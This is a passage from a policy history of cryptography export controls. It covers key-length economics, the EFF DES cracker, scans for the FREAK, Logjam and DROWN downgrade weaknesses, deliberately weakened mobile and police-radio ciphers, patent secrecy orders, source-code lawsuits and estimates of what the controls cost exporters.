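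The wiretap figures suggest that the controls mattered less for telephones. If the controls had been the main obstacle to encryption, police should have encountered many more encrypted calls soon after January 2000, but they encountered hardly any for over a decade. Phone companies and handset makers had to build encryption into their systems before most callers could use it, and customers were not demanding it.

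## Codebreaking tests and internet measurements of export-grade encryption

Until January 2000 most foreign users of Netscape's browser had to rely on 40-bit keys. Anyone with enough computers can test how much protection such a key gives by trying to break it and timing the attempt. Researchers did this several times in the 1990s and published their results. From 2015 others scanned the internet to count the servers that still accepted export-grade encryption, which its makers had deliberately weakened so that they could sell it abroad.

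### Why a key-length limit ages

The simplest attack on an encrypted message is to try every key until one produces readable text. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, and on average an attacker has to try half of them:

average time = 2ⁿ⁻¹ ÷ keys tested per second

A machine that tests 90 billion keys a second can try all 40-bit keys in about 12 seconds and all 56-bit keys in a little over nine days. It would find the right key in half that time on average. A 128-bit key would take it more than a billion times the age of the universe.

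These times are approximate because a machine tests keys for some ciphers more slowly than for others. Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996) estimated in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* that such differences are equivalent to adding at most about eight bits to the key, which would make a search take 256 times as long. Even then, the same machine would try every key of a 40-bit cipher in under an hour.

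Blaze and colleagues also assumed that the computing power available for a given price doubles every 18 months. On that assumption, a key loses one bit of strength every 18 months. The 40-bit limit for mass-market software dates from 1992, so by January 2000 a 40-bit key had lost about five bits and cost roughly a thirtieth as much to break. Officials could have kept the cost of an attack constant by raising the limit one bit every 18 months.

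Exporters mostly lost sales when a limit on computer exports became outdated, but an outdated limit on encryption key length also left their customers' data easier to decrypt. The key limit was useful to the NSA only while the agency could break keys of the permitted length. As computing became cheaper, other people could break them too.

### The cost of a key in 1996

In 1995 two graduate students at the École Polytechnique in Paris took a few days to find a 40-bit key of the kind Netscape used. They used the school's idle computers, so the search cost them nothing.

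Blaze and six other specialists published their report the following January. IEEE's *Minimal key lengths for symmetric ciphers for commercial security* (1996) notes that the Business Software Alliance, an industry body, had hired them, and that the report seems to have come out of a one-day meeting. Software companies wanted looser controls, but readers could check the report's estimates using the price and speed of the chips. For example, a $200 programmable chip could test 30 million keys a second. Mounted on a $400 card, it would find a 40-bit key in about five hours on average. If it ran continuously for three years, each key it found would cost eight cents.

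| Attacker's budget | Equipment | Average time for a 40-bit key | Average time for a 56-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing | Idle computers | 1 week | Infeasible |
| $400 | One programmable chip | 5 hours | 38 years |
| $10,000 | 25 programmable chips | 12 minutes | 556 days |
| $300,000 | Custom chips | 0.18 seconds | 3 hours |
| $10 million | Custom chips | 0.005 seconds | 6 minutes |
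| $300 million | Custom chips | 0.0002 seconds | 12 seconds |

Companies could export encryption with keys of up to 40 bits, but Blaze and colleagues recommended at least 75 bits to keep out a rich company or an intelligence agency. They calculated that even an attacker with $300 million would need 70 days to find a 75-bit key. Because secrets and equipment can last for decades, they added about 14 bits to allow for the next 20 years of progress in computing and advised at least 90 bits for new systems.

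Encrypting with a 128-bit key takes a computer little more work than encrypting with a 40-bit key, so Blaze and colleagues saw no practical reason to build products with different strengths for different messages.

The 40-bit limit was probably too low to keep out amateurs even when officials agreed to it. By the 18-month rule, a $400 card in late 1992 would have been a quarter as fast as the one from late 1995, but it would still have found a key in less than a day. Lenstra and Verheul's *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* assumes that DES, the government's 56-bit standard, was strong enough for commercial use until 1982 and works forward from there. A 40-bit key is 16 bits shorter, which equals 24 years at 18 months a bit, so by this standard 40 bits stopped being enough in about 1958.

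### Breaking DES

In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, used about 250 university workstations to find a 40-bit key in three and a half hours, winning a contest run by the company RSA. Volunteers found the contest's 56-bit DES key later that year by sharing the search over the internet.

In early 1998, volunteers broke another DES key in 40 days. According to the University of Hong Kong's *Brute Force Attacks on DES*, they used 50,000 processors and searched about 85 percent of the possible keys. Few criminals or companies could borrow that many computers without attracting attention, so supporters of DES could still call it safe in practice.

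The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group that opposed the controls, answered this by building a machine to search for DES keys. Engineers had discussed the idea for two decades, and Whitfield Diffie's foreword to the book about the machine, which EFF (1998) put online, lists papers on it from 1977 onwards. The machine took less than a year to build and cost under $250,000, according to EFF's announcement. An ordinary PC controlled custom chips, each with 24 search units. Each unit tested 2.5 million keys a second, according to O'Reilly, the book's publisher. The units discarded keys that produced obvious nonsense and passed the rest to the PC for a stricter test.

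On 15 July 1998 the machine found the key to RSA's latest challenge after 56 hours. EFF put its speed at 88 billion keys a second. A Rambus page about the design gives 92 billion, from more than 37,000 working units. The search was lucky, since the machine had tried only about a quarter of the keys, according to Microsoft's *Symmetric Key Length*. An average search would have taken about four and a half days. Even without the luck, the machine was roughly five times as fast as the 50,000 processors.

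Six months later, EFF's machine and nearly 100,000 PCs broke another DES key in 22 hours and 15 minutes. EFF's *Cracking DES* gives their combined speed as 245 billion keys a second.

| Date | Key | Equipment | Time | American export limit at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 40 bits | A school's idle computers | A few days | 40 bits for mass-market software |
| January 1997 | 40 bits | About 250 university workstations | 3.5 hours | 40 bits, or 56 for companies developing key recovery |
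| Early 1998 | 56 bits | 50,000 processors | 40 days | 40 bits, or 56 for companies developing key recovery |
| July 1998 | 56 bits | EFF's machine, under $250,000 | 56 hours | 40 bits, or 56 for companies developing key recovery |
| January 1999 | 56 bits | EFF's machine and nearly 100,000 PCs | 22 hours | 56 bits to all but a few countries |

Blaze and colleagues had estimated in 1996 that $300,000 of custom chips could find a DES key in three hours. EFF spent slightly less, but its machine would have needed about 36 times as long on average. Much of the difference is probably because Blaze and colleagues assumed an attacker would buy chips in large numbers, while EFF spent most of its budget on research and design that a second machine would not have needed. A factor of 36 is equivalent to about five bits of key length. This difference matters for a 56-bit key, but EFF's machine would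 still find a 40-bit key in a few seconds.

The tests broke one key at a time, while an intelligence agency may want to read millions of messages. If EFF's machine had run for three years, breaking each 56-bit DES key would have cost about $1,000, and each 40-bit key less than two cents. Reading a million separately encrypted messages would then cost around $16,000 with 40-bit keys and $1 billion with 56-bit keys. An agency that built many machines would pay much less per key, perhaps close to the $38 that Blaze and colleagues estimated for DES. But 56-bit keys would still cost far more to break than 40-bit keys, which helps explain why the NSA resisted a change of only 16 bits. The public tests showed that DES could not protect a valuable secret from a determined attacker, but not that anyone could read DES traffic in bulk.

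### Old modes on modern servers

In the 1990s, owners of secure websites who wanted foreign customers had to accept the weak keys in those customers' browsers. The designers of SSL, the system that encrypts web connections, therefore built export-grade modes into it. *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016) traces these modes from the 1995 and 1996 versions of SSL to its successor, TLS, in 1999. The designers dropped them from the next version of TLS, according to InfoconDB's *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (2016), but many server owners left them switched on so that old browsers could still connect.

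The export-grade modes cut the key that encrypts the data to 40 bits and the keys for RSA and Diffie–Hellman, two methods of agreeing on that key over an open network, to 512 bits. RSA and Diffie–Hellman need much longer keys because attackers know mathematical shortcuts that are faster than trying every possibility. *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation*, a table of current American standards, lists a 3,072-bit RSA key as being as strong as a 128-bit data-encryption key.

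At the start of a connection, a browser and a server agree on an encryption method that both support. In a downgrade attack, someone who controls part of the network between them interferes with that agreement so that they use a weak method even though both support a strong one.

Researchers announced a downgrade attack called FREAK on 3 March 2015, fifteen years after most of the controls ended. Karthikeyan Bhargavan of the French institute INRIA and colleagues had discovered that bugs in many browsers let an attacker force them to accept 512-bit RSA keys. Each day, Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) at the University of Michigan contacted every public internet address that offered secure web pages and tested whether the server accepted export-grade RSA, which the attack also required. On 3 March, 26.3 percent of the servers did. Among servers with a certificate that browsers trust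 as proof of identity, the share was 36.7 percent.

Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) reports that researchers broke a 512-bit export-grade key belonging to the NSA's public website for about $100. Servers often kept the same key until someone restarted them, so an attacker could use one broken key against many visitors.

By about 10 March the share had fallen to 11.8 percent of all servers and 6.5 percent of those with trusted certificates. The quick fall among trusted servers suggests that a few large hosting companies changed thousands of machines at once. The share among the million most popular domains fell only from 9.6 to 8.5 percent. Those still on the list included the US Senate, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the University of Michigan itself.

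A separate team at Royal Holloway, University of London, scanned every address in IPv4, the internet's older addressing system, in eight hours. The team found that under 10 percent of servers still accepted export-grade RSA a week after the announcement, roughly confirming the Michigan result. Help Net Security's *Search for vulnerable servers unearths weak, thousands-times repeated RSA keys* reports that many servers shared the same weak keys.

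The Logjam study, published two months after FREAK, examined export-grade Diffie–Hellman. In March 2015, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues scanned the public address space and the million most popular domains, using an adapted scanning program to offer each server the weak method and record whether it accepted (*Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, 2019). About 539,000 of the popular domains had secure sites, and 8.4 percent of these accepted the weak method, as did 3.4 percent of all servers with trusted certificates.

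Logjam exploited a flaw in the design of TLS itself, so fixing a few browser bugs would not have stopped it. Most of the exposed servers used one of two 512-bit prime numbers that had come with popular server software. After about a week of computing for each prime, Adrian and colleagues could break an individual connection in about a minute. Browser makers responded by refusing short Diffie–Hellman keys.

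Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues (2016), in *DROWN*, found the widest exposure. Early in 2016 they scanned eight ports, the numbered channels on which servers offer web and email services. They tried three kinds of connection on each open port, including one that requested a 40-bit export cipher. SSLv2, the 1995 version of SSL, was still running on 17 percent of web servers, but 33 percent were exposed because many owners used the same RSA key on a modern website and an old machine, often an email server. An attacker could use the old machine's weak encryption to recover messages sent to the website, even if the visitor's browser had never supported SSLv2. The team carried out this attack for $440 in under eight hours on rented computers.

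| Study | Scan | Weakness | All secure web servers | Servers with trusted certificates | Popular secure sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FREAK | 3 March 2015 | 512-bit RSA | 26.3% | 36.7% | 9.6% |
| Logjam | March 2015 | 512-bit Diffie–Hellman | Not given | 3.4% | 8.4% |
| DROWN | January–February 2016 | SSLv2, including 40-bit ciphers | 33% | 22% | 25% |

The percentages do not add up to a total, because many servers appear in more than one row.

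### How much of this to blame on export rules

The link to the controls is clearest for FREAK and Logjam, since the 512-bit modes existed because of American export rules and served no technical need. But the rules did not require anyone to keep the modes after January 2000. Software makers left them in their products, server owners did not turn them off, and browser programmers made the mistakes behind FREAK.

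Short keys were only one cause of DROWN. SSLv2 had other serious flaws, and the attack also depended on a weakness in RSA messages that researchers had known about since 1998. A faster version, which worked against 26 percent of web servers, relied on bugs in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption program. One bug involved parts of a key that a browser sends unencrypted, a feature SSLv2 included to support 40-bit export keys. The export rules had therefore made the program more complicated even for people who used strong keys. Another bug let outsiders use export ciphers that the server's owner had switched off, so some careful owners were exposed without knowing it.

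Old software would have caused security problems even without export controls, and attackers have also exploited outdated methods that nobody weakened for export. But without the controls, the old software would probably have used stronger keys, because strong encryption took so little extra work.

### Exposure without known victims

A scan can show that a server would accept a weak method, but not that anyone exploited it. An attacker also had to be on the network between the visitor and the server, and FREAK worked only if the visitor's browser had a particular bug, which Chrome on Windows and then-current versions of Firefox did not have. DROWN typically recovered only about one in a thousand recorded connections, though one could reveal a password.

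David Adrian, who worked on all three studies, told Threatpost (2016) that probably none of the attacks had been used in practice, except "maybe FREAK by governments". This was an informed guess, made without a count of victims. A spy agency that recorded traffic and broke the keys later would leave little evidence. The scans also began in 2015, so they can't show how many servers were exposed in 2005, when there were fewer websites but probably more old software.

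Server owners fixed some weaknesses faster than others. Threatpost reports that by August 2016, fewer than 10 percent of servers still supported export-grade RSA and about 1 percent supported export-grade Diffie–Hellman, but 16 percent were still exposed to DROWN, half the share found the previous winter. Adrian explained that owners could deal with FREAK and Logjam by changing a setting, but for DROWN they had to find an old program that might be on another server in another country.

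In 2016, Aviram and colleagues found about 6 million web servers that supported SSLv2. In mid-2024 the SANS Internet Storm Center, using data from the search engine Shodan, counted about 492,000, or 0.3 percent. Kopriva (2025), in *SSL 2.0 turns 30 this Sunday*, found nearly 423,000 addresses in February 2025, more than half of them in the United States, Kazakhstan and Tunisia. The counts come from different scanners, but the fall is far too large for that to explain it. The remaining servers endanger a modern website only if they share a key with it.

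Popular websites have changed even more. For *Top 1 Million Analysis*, Helme (2026) connected to 819,002 of them on 13 June 2026. Only 106 chose the 1999 version of TLS, and none of the Diffie–Hellman keys he lists was shorter than 2,048 bits. But he recorded the method each site chose for a modern visitor. Most sites that were open to FREAK in 2015 would have passed the same test, because they used strong encryption unless someone interfered. A scanner has to request the weak modes to find out whether they are gone. Shadowserver, a security organisation, still does this for export-grade RSA, and its *SSL FREAK Report* rates the problem as low in severity.

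### Hidden weaknesses in phones and police radios

Anyone could learn that an export browser used 40-bit keys, but buyers of some phones and radios had no similar warning that their encryption was weak. The European standards body ETSI kept those ciphers secret, and their nominal keys were longer than 40 bits.

GEA-1 protected data on early mobile internet connections from the late 1990s. It had a 64-bit key, but Beierle, Derbez and colleagues found in *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* (2021) that it gave only 40 bits of protection. Two of the cipher's three internal registers could start in only 2⁴⁰ combinations, which made an attack about 17 million times easier than the key length implied.

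The researchers had several reasons to think GEA-1's weakness was deliberate. They tried about a million similar designs with random settings and found none nearly as weak. The original design requirements specified a cipher that companies could export under the rules of the time. After the study appeared, ETSI confirmed that export rules had limited the cipher's strength. ETSI had told manufacturers to stop including GEA-1 in new phones from 2013, but the researchers found it in several later models.

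TEA1 is one of the original ciphers for TETRA, a radio system for police forces, other emergency services and industry. Many European police forces used a different cipher, TEA2, while TEA1 was for wider sale. Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels extracted the ciphers from a radio they had bought and described them in *All Cops Are Broadcasting* (2023). TEA1 starts with an 80-bit key but reduces it to 32 bits before use. A machine as fast as EFF's could try every 32-bit key in about a twentieth of a second. ETSI replied that export regulations had determined TEA1's strength, and it rejected the word "backdoor".

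ETSI, the body responsible for the standards, acknowledged the link to export rules, which is stronger evidence than a codebreaker's inference. But it did not publish the negotiations, so outsiders can't tell which governments insisted on 40 or 32 bits, or whether they had reasons besides export policy. The cases also show that other countries' rules, not just American ones, weakened encryption.

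Owners of TETRA radios that use TEA1 have to change to another cipher or add a separate layer of encryption, because choosing a better key doesn't fix the weakness. In August 2025 the same researchers reported that one product for adding such a layer reduced its 128-bit key to 56 bits, the length EFF had broken in 1998. Nobody has published a worldwide count of radios that still use TEA1, and an internet scan can't provide one, because a researcher has to be within range of a radio network to test it.

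## Court files and secrecy orders: effects on research

In the late 1970s American cryptographers could not be sure that the law allowed them to publish their methods openly, as the researchers who broke DES keys and scanned web servers later did. The munitions rules also covered technical data, so even a lecture could need a licence.

### A letter and two secrecy orders

In July 1977, Joseph Meyer wrote to the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, about a symposium it was planning. He warned that presenting certain papers on cryptography might expose their authors and the IEEE to prosecution. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that Meyer gave only his home address but worked for the NSA.

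The IEEE held the symposium despite Meyer's letter, but the letter led Martin Hellman of Stanford, one of the inventors of public-key encryption, to take legal advice and present his students' papers for them. He recalls in SciLogs' *The Professor vs. the NSA* that a student stood silently beside him while he spoke. The government took no action, and a Senate committee later found that Meyer had written the letter on his own initiative.

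Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office must issue a secrecy order forbidding an inventor to disclose an invention if the head of a defence agency believes that disclosure would harm national security. An inventor who disobeys can face two years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order on 21 April 1978. He had invented an encryption device with a government research grant, and a university foundation had applied for the patent. The order gave no reason, end date or means of appeal. It also required him to name everyone who had seen his technical report, though the department's secretary might have sent copies to anyone who asked. Davida told Congress that he worried about having to prove he had not leaked it. After newspapers covered the story, the Patent Office withdrew the order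 in June.

At about the same time, Carl Nicolai and his partners received a secrecy order covering a cheap voice scrambler for telephones and radios. Two NSA directorates opposed secrecy, and one official argued that the inventors had used well-known techniques, according to an internal NSA history quoted in the comments on Schneier (2021), *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s*. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, requested the order anyway to "err on the side of national security". The Patent Office lifted it on 11 October 1978, nine days before the inventors would have lost the right to claim their original filing date in foreign applications.

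Inman called the Davida order a bureaucratic error because the material had already appeared in print. He then required a board of senior staff to approve any new request. By 1980 the NSA had only seven secrecy orders in force, six of them on inventions more than 40 years old, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980).

Most orders went to people who already did secret work. In fiscal year 1979 the Patent Office received 107,409 applications and issued 243 secrecy orders, 200 of them on applications already marked classified. But inventors who did not do secret work had little protection. No court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was justified. Inventors had filed only 29 compensation claims with the Defense Department since 1945, while the armed forces' patent board had requested more than 41,000 orders over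 roughly the same period.

### Grants and voluntary review

The NSA also tried to influence which research the government paid for. In April 1977 two of its officials told the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, that a presidential directive gave the NSA control over cryptographic work. The NSF had already checked and been told that no such directive covered research. It agreed to let the NSA comment on grant proposals but kept the final decision.

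In August 1980 the NSF told Leonard Adleman, one of the inventors of RSA encryption, that it would not fund parts of his proposal. Inman phoned him the next day to offer NSA money instead. Adleman did not want it, because he feared the agency might classify his results and cut off his funds if he objected. The NSF approved his grant that December, on condition that he show it any results that might need classifying and wait up to 60 days before publishing them. MIT objected to the same terms for his colleague Ronald Rivest and negotiated new wording. Rivest received his grant in September 1981. He had applied a year early, so the dispute may not have delayed his work much.

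The NSA had practical reasons to worry about published research. Some American encryption equipment dated from soon after the Second World War, and the agency was designing replacements to last until 2030. A published discovery could shorten the useful life of both, or alert foreign governments to weaknesses in their own codes. But as Wallerstein points out, businesses needed good encryption to prevent fraud and sabotage, so too much secrecy could also harm national security.

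At the NSA's request, the American Council on Education set up a group of academics, university administrators and the agency's own lawyer to look for a compromise. The group rejected compulsory review and proposed that authors send papers to the NSA when submitting them to a journal. The agency would suggest changes, and an author who disagreed could ask a five-member committee for its opinion. Nobody had to take part or accept the advice. Davida, a member, dissented because he thought a voluntary system might lead to a compulsory one.

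By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised security concerns about two, both of which it resolved with the authors. The field published fewer than 100 papers a year, so the agency was seeing a substantial share. The review was still running in 1996. That year, the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* reported that the NSA had asked for only a few changes and that the review seemed not to have had a lasting chilling effect on academic research.

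The low number of objections is good evidence that reviewers rarely interfered with the papers they saw. It is weaker evidence about whether researchers were deterred, since those who avoided a sensitive subject had nothing to submit. MIT also routinely sent its cryptography papers to the NSA, so the number of submissions partly reflects one university's policy. Still, public cryptography grew in these years, which makes it unlikely that researchers were severely deterred.

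Export rules could also affect other computing research. In February 1980 the Commerce Department used them to bar foreign scientists from a conference on computer technology in California. It relented after the State Department objected, but set conditions on what technical information participants could share.

### Four disputes over code

In May 1978, Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that the munitions rules were unconstitutional where they required private researchers to get permission before publishing ideas about cryptography. Lawyers at the NSA and the Defense Department disagreed. The Justice Department opinion did not become public until a House subcommittee released it in 1980, and it did not bind the courts.

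By the 1990s the main disputes were about distributing programs. In *RIP George Davida, veteran of the original crypto wars*, Patti (2026) credits Davida with defending research, Hellman with defending discussion and Philip Zimmermann with defending distribution. Source code was the hardest case because it was both a published method and a working tool.

The engineer Philip Karn wanted to export Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* and a disk containing source code printed in it. In 1994 the State Department ruled that he could send the book anywhere but needed a licence for the disk. Officials argued that the disk was more useful because each program was in its own file, ready to turn into working software. But a foreign reader could type or scan the same code from the book, so the restriction delayed its use abroad by hours or days at most.

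Karn sued, and a federal judge in Washington ruled against him in March 1996. The judge held that courts could not review the decision to put the disk on the munitions list. He assumed for the sake of argument that the code was protected speech, but found the restriction lawful because the government was concerned with what the code could do rather than the ideas it expressed. After control of most encryption moved to the Commerce Department at the end of 1996, an appeals court sent the case back for reconsideration. The January 2000 rules then made the case moot.

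Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a graduate student at Berkeley. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he could publish the code and a paper explaining it, and officials told him he would need a licence. They did not make clear until 1995, after he had sued, that he could publish the paper without one. A rule that requires permission before publication is called a prior restraint, and American courts rarely allow one. Stender (1998), in *Too Many Secrets*, notes that the judge in California applied this principle to encryption licences in 1996 and observed that courts in earlier cases had rejected vague claims of danger to national security.

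Bernstein won in the trial court and, in May 1999, by two votes to one on appeal. The appeals judges objected that officials could refuse a licence for almost any security reason, without a firm deadline or court review. That September the appeals court agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew its opinion. The government loosened the rules before the rehearing. Bernstein challenged the new rules too, but in 2003 the trial judge dismissed the case because the government did not intend to enforce them against him.

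Peter Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio, and wanted to put encryption programs on his website. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs needed an export licence. He could export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code without a licence, but not an electronic copy. Junger did not apply for a licence. A trial judge ruled against him in 1998, reasoning that source code is mainly a functional device. In April 2000 an appeals court reversed that decision and held that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers source code. It told the trial court to consider the new export rules, but no ruling on them followed.

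| Decision | Is source code protected speech? | Was the licence requirement lawful? | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karn, trial court, 1996 | Assumed | Yes | Sent back in 1997, later moot |
| Bernstein, trial court, 1996–97 | Yes | No | Not binding on other judges |
| Bernstein, appeals court, May 1999 | Yes, in this case | No | Withdrawn in September 1999 |
| Junger, trial court, 1998 | Mostly not | Yes | Reversed in 2000 |
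| Junger, appeals court, April 2000 | Yes | Not decided | Binding on federal courts in four states |

These rulings left no settled national rule. A federal appeals court binds only the lower federal courts in its own region, and the Supreme Court never heard any of the three cases. The strongest opinion against the licences lost its force when the court withdrew it, and the changes of 2000 removed most of the reason to continue the lawsuits.

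Even the surviving Junger decision does not stop the government from regulating code, because a court can accept that a program is speech and still uphold a rule aimed at what the program does. A federal appeals court in New York did this in 2001, upholding an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs.

Zimmermann's case never reached a court. He released PGP in 1991, and others soon put it on the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated for about three years whether he had exported a munition without a licence. They closed the case in January 1996 without bringing charges or explaining why.

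Prosecutors never charged Zimmermann, so no judge decided whether putting a program on an American server counted as exporting it under the old rules. For three years the investigation left him facing a possible prison sentence, but it did not stop PGP from spreading. MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book in 1995.

### Patents kept secret in wartime

Court cases show how a few people responded to restrictions. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, looked for a wider effect by studying the Second World War, when the Patent Office ordered about 11,200 applications kept secret, roughly one in 25. Radar, synthetic rubber and cryptography were among the fields with the highest shares of secret applications. Gross identified 8,475 of the applications in government archives and left out those from the atomic bomb project.

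Gross first asked whether firms kept patenting in fields where officials had made many of their applications secret. Firms with a higher share of secret applications were more likely to stop patenting in those fields, and the effect was still visible in 1960. It came mainly from small firms and from firms without contracts from the government's wartime research office. Patent data cannot show whether these firms gave up the research or only stopped applying for patents. Gross thinks they did less research, because small firms reacted more even though large firms would have found it easier to rely on trade secrets instead of patents.

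Gross's second comparison uses the end of the war, when officials lifted nearly all the remaining orders on 30 November 1945. An invention filed in 1940 could stay secret for years, while one filed in 1945 might stay secret for months. Simply comparing secret patents with open ones would be misleading, because officials chose the more important inventions for secrecy. Gross therefore used the difference-in-differences method, as the study of the China Rule did. He compared the gap between secret and open patents filed in the early years with the same gap for those filed at the end of the war.

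He measured the gap by comparing how likely later patents were to cite each group, within the same technical class. On this measure, among inventors without research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to receive a citation than those from 1940. The pattern did not appear among about 13,000 other patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left open. It was also absent from firms' citations of their own patents, as one would expect, since a firm already knew about its own secret inventions.

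The gap was largest in patents filed three or four years later and then faded, so the orders seem to have delayed follow-on work without permanently suppressing ideas. The main weakness of this evidence is that the Patent Office began printing citations only in 1947, so some early follow-on work is missing. Gross found a similar pattern when he traced new technical words from patent titles instead of citations.

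To measure commercial use, he searched five editions of the chemical company Du Pont's product catalogue for new chemical terms from the patents. About 10 percent of the terms from patents that officials had never considered for secrecy appeared there. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946, but the difference had disappeared by 1949. The catalogue covers only one company, and competitors may have sold products that did the same job.

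The loss could be greater for an inventor who depended on a single buyer. David Pelton Moore told the House subcommittee that a miners' union had planned to finance production of his new explosive until he received a secrecy order in March 1956. The order lasted about a year, and the union lost interest.

Gross also found that the secrecy orders seemed to work. Words from secret patents did not become much more common in books and other patents until 1945. This is evidence that the inventions stayed out of print, but it doesn't show what foreign spies learned.

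A newer study, *Do patents enable disclosure?* (de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri, 2024), supports the finding on later invention. It matched inventions under secrecy orders with similar ones that were not, and found much less follow-on invention after secrecy orders, whether measured by citations or by similar wording in later patents. Officials choose which inventions to keep secret, and matching can't fully correct for that, so Gross's use of the sudden end of wartime secrecy is the stronger test of whether secrecy reduces later invention.

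Secrecy orders are still in use. The Federation of American Scientists (2014) reported 5,520 in force in September 2014, 97 of them new that year. Steven Aftergood, who tracks the orders for the federation, says in FA Magazine's *Congratulations, Your Genius Patent Is Now a Military Secret* that most of the inventions the government releases are fairly mundane. The article reports no clear evidence that the law holds back technology. But the released inventions may be less important than those still secret, and even an ordinary invention can help later inventors.

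### From patents to published cryptography

The wartime results apply best to cases like Davida's, where the government forbade all disclosure, and probably overstate the effect of the 1990s export rules on academic research. Karn's book was sold openly, Bernstein could eventually publish his paper, and Americans could teach and use strong encryption at home. Engineers in 1943 could not read secret patents, but a cryptographer who read Bernstein's paper could write a new program.

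Wartime firms also lost the exclusive right to sell their inventions while they waited. That loss may explain much of why they withdrew from affected fields, but it matters less to academics, who mainly want others to read and cite their work. Programmers who wanted to share working code are the closest parallel to the wartime firms. Like the small firms in Gross's study, many had no government customer and little money for lawyers.

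### People who left no court file

Karn, Bernstein and Junger were unusual in being willing to spend years in court. A student who dropped a project after reading the export rules, or a programmer who quietly removed encryption from a free program, would not appear in any court case. Court files therefore can't show how common such decisions were. The burden on a typical researcher may also have been lighter than the files suggest, because people with the worst experiences had the most reason to sue.

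Some development work moved abroad, or started there, to avoid the rules. In January 1999 RSA Data Security opened an Australian subsidiary around two local programmers so that it could sell strong encryption developed outside the United States. FreeS/WAN, a free program for encrypting internet traffic, had an American sponsor but relied on programmers in other countries and refused code from Americans. Network Associates announced a Swiss version of PGP in 1998 for a similar purpose.

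These examples concern software products, and in each case the company or sponsor stayed in the United States, so they are not evidence that academic cryptographers emigrated. The surveys of foreign encryption do not show whether academics left either, because they counted products by country and did not examine whether the work would otherwise have been done in the United States.

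## Estimates of what the controls cost exporters

Export controls led American companies to spend money on RSA Data Security's Australian subsidiary and the Swiss version of PGP, but firms rarely publish such expenses. Economists therefore have to estimate the cost of the controls, using three main methods.

Economists can ask firms how much they lost. Managers know what they spend on licence paperwork, but they can't count the customers who never approached them, and companies that want looser rules have a reason to overstate their losses. Economists can also model the trade that would have taken place without a control. *How Stringent Export Controls on Emerging Technologies Would Harm the U.S. Economy* (2019), from the Washington think tank ITIF, used this method to forecast that rules that officials were still drafting would cost exporters between $14.1 billion and $56.3 billion over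 five years. The range is wide because nobody yet knew how strict the rules would be. A third method is to compare affected and unaffected firms before and after a rule takes effect, as the study of the China Rule did. This gives the best evidence that the rule caused a loss, but the result applies only to that rule and those firms.

### The 1987 estimate

A National Academies panel on export controls used a mixture of these methods in its 1987 report. The consultant who did the work for the panel, Finan, in *Estimate of Direct Economic Costs Associated with U.S. National Security Controls*, put the direct, short-run cost to the American economy at $9.3 billion in 1985:

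| Component | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Lost sales to Western countries | 5.9 |
| Lost sales to the Soviet bloc | 1.4 |
| Administrative cost to firms | 0.5 |
| Research that firms could no longer fund | 0.5 |
| Sales that officials refused to license | 0.5 |
| Lost profits | 0.5 |
| Total | 9.3 |

To estimate the largest item, Finan started with analytic instruments, such as laboratory devices that identify chemicals. American officials had loosened and then tightened their reading of rules that the allies shared, so he could isolate the effect of American strictness on exports. He estimated the loss at 7 to 12 percent of sales. He then applied a 10 percent rate to all goods that needed an individual licence for sale to CoCom countries other than Canada.

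Finan set the other rates largely by judgment, based on interviews and a survey of firms. He used a rate about a quarter higher for most other Western countries. He halved the rate for bulk licences, which covered many shipments at once, and used a tenth of it for goods that needed no advance approval.

Nearly two-thirds of the total therefore depends on evidence from one type of product. If the rate were 7 percent instead of 10, the loss in Western sales would be $4.1 billion, and at 12 percent it would be $7.1 billion. Finan saw no clear reason to think that instruments were unusual. But he judged that buyers of the most advanced American goods had few other suppliers, so a rate based on instruments may be too high for those goods.

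The figure for the Soviet bloc depends even more on assumptions. Western Europe and Japan sold the bloc about $16 billion of manufactured goods in 1985, while American firms sold well under $1 billion. Finan assumed that nine-tenths of the European and Japanese sales needed no individual licence, and that American firms would have won a tenth of those sales under rules more like their competitors'. That gives $1.4 billion in lost sales, while a similar calculation for licensed goods alone gave $0.1 billion. European firms were closer to the bloc and had longer business ties there, as Finan acknowledged, so American firms might have sold little more under any rules.

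Research spending and profits both come out of sales revenue, so Finan's total counts some dollars twice by adding lost research and lost profits to lost sales. Without those two items, the total is $8.3 billion. But Finan also left out several costs that he had no good way to measure, including lost sales of services, foreign manufacturers' decisions to avoid American parts, and small firms that gave up on exporting. He considered his total conservative, and the National Academies panel warned that knowledge of the commercial effects would never be complete.

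Finan's account of where the costs fell is more reliable. About 97 percent of licensed sales went to Western countries. He judged that controls on goods of low or medium military importance did the most commercial damage, because customers could buy those goods elsewhere, and added the least to security. On his figures, most of the cost came from controls on trade among friendly countries, not from keeping computers out of the Soviet Union.

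Finan also calculated that the controls had reduced employment by 188,000 jobs and national output by $17.1 billion, figures that the Los Angeles Times repeated in *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*. He got the output figure by doubling each dollar of lost exports and tripling each dollar of lost research, because workers and suppliers who lose income also spend less.

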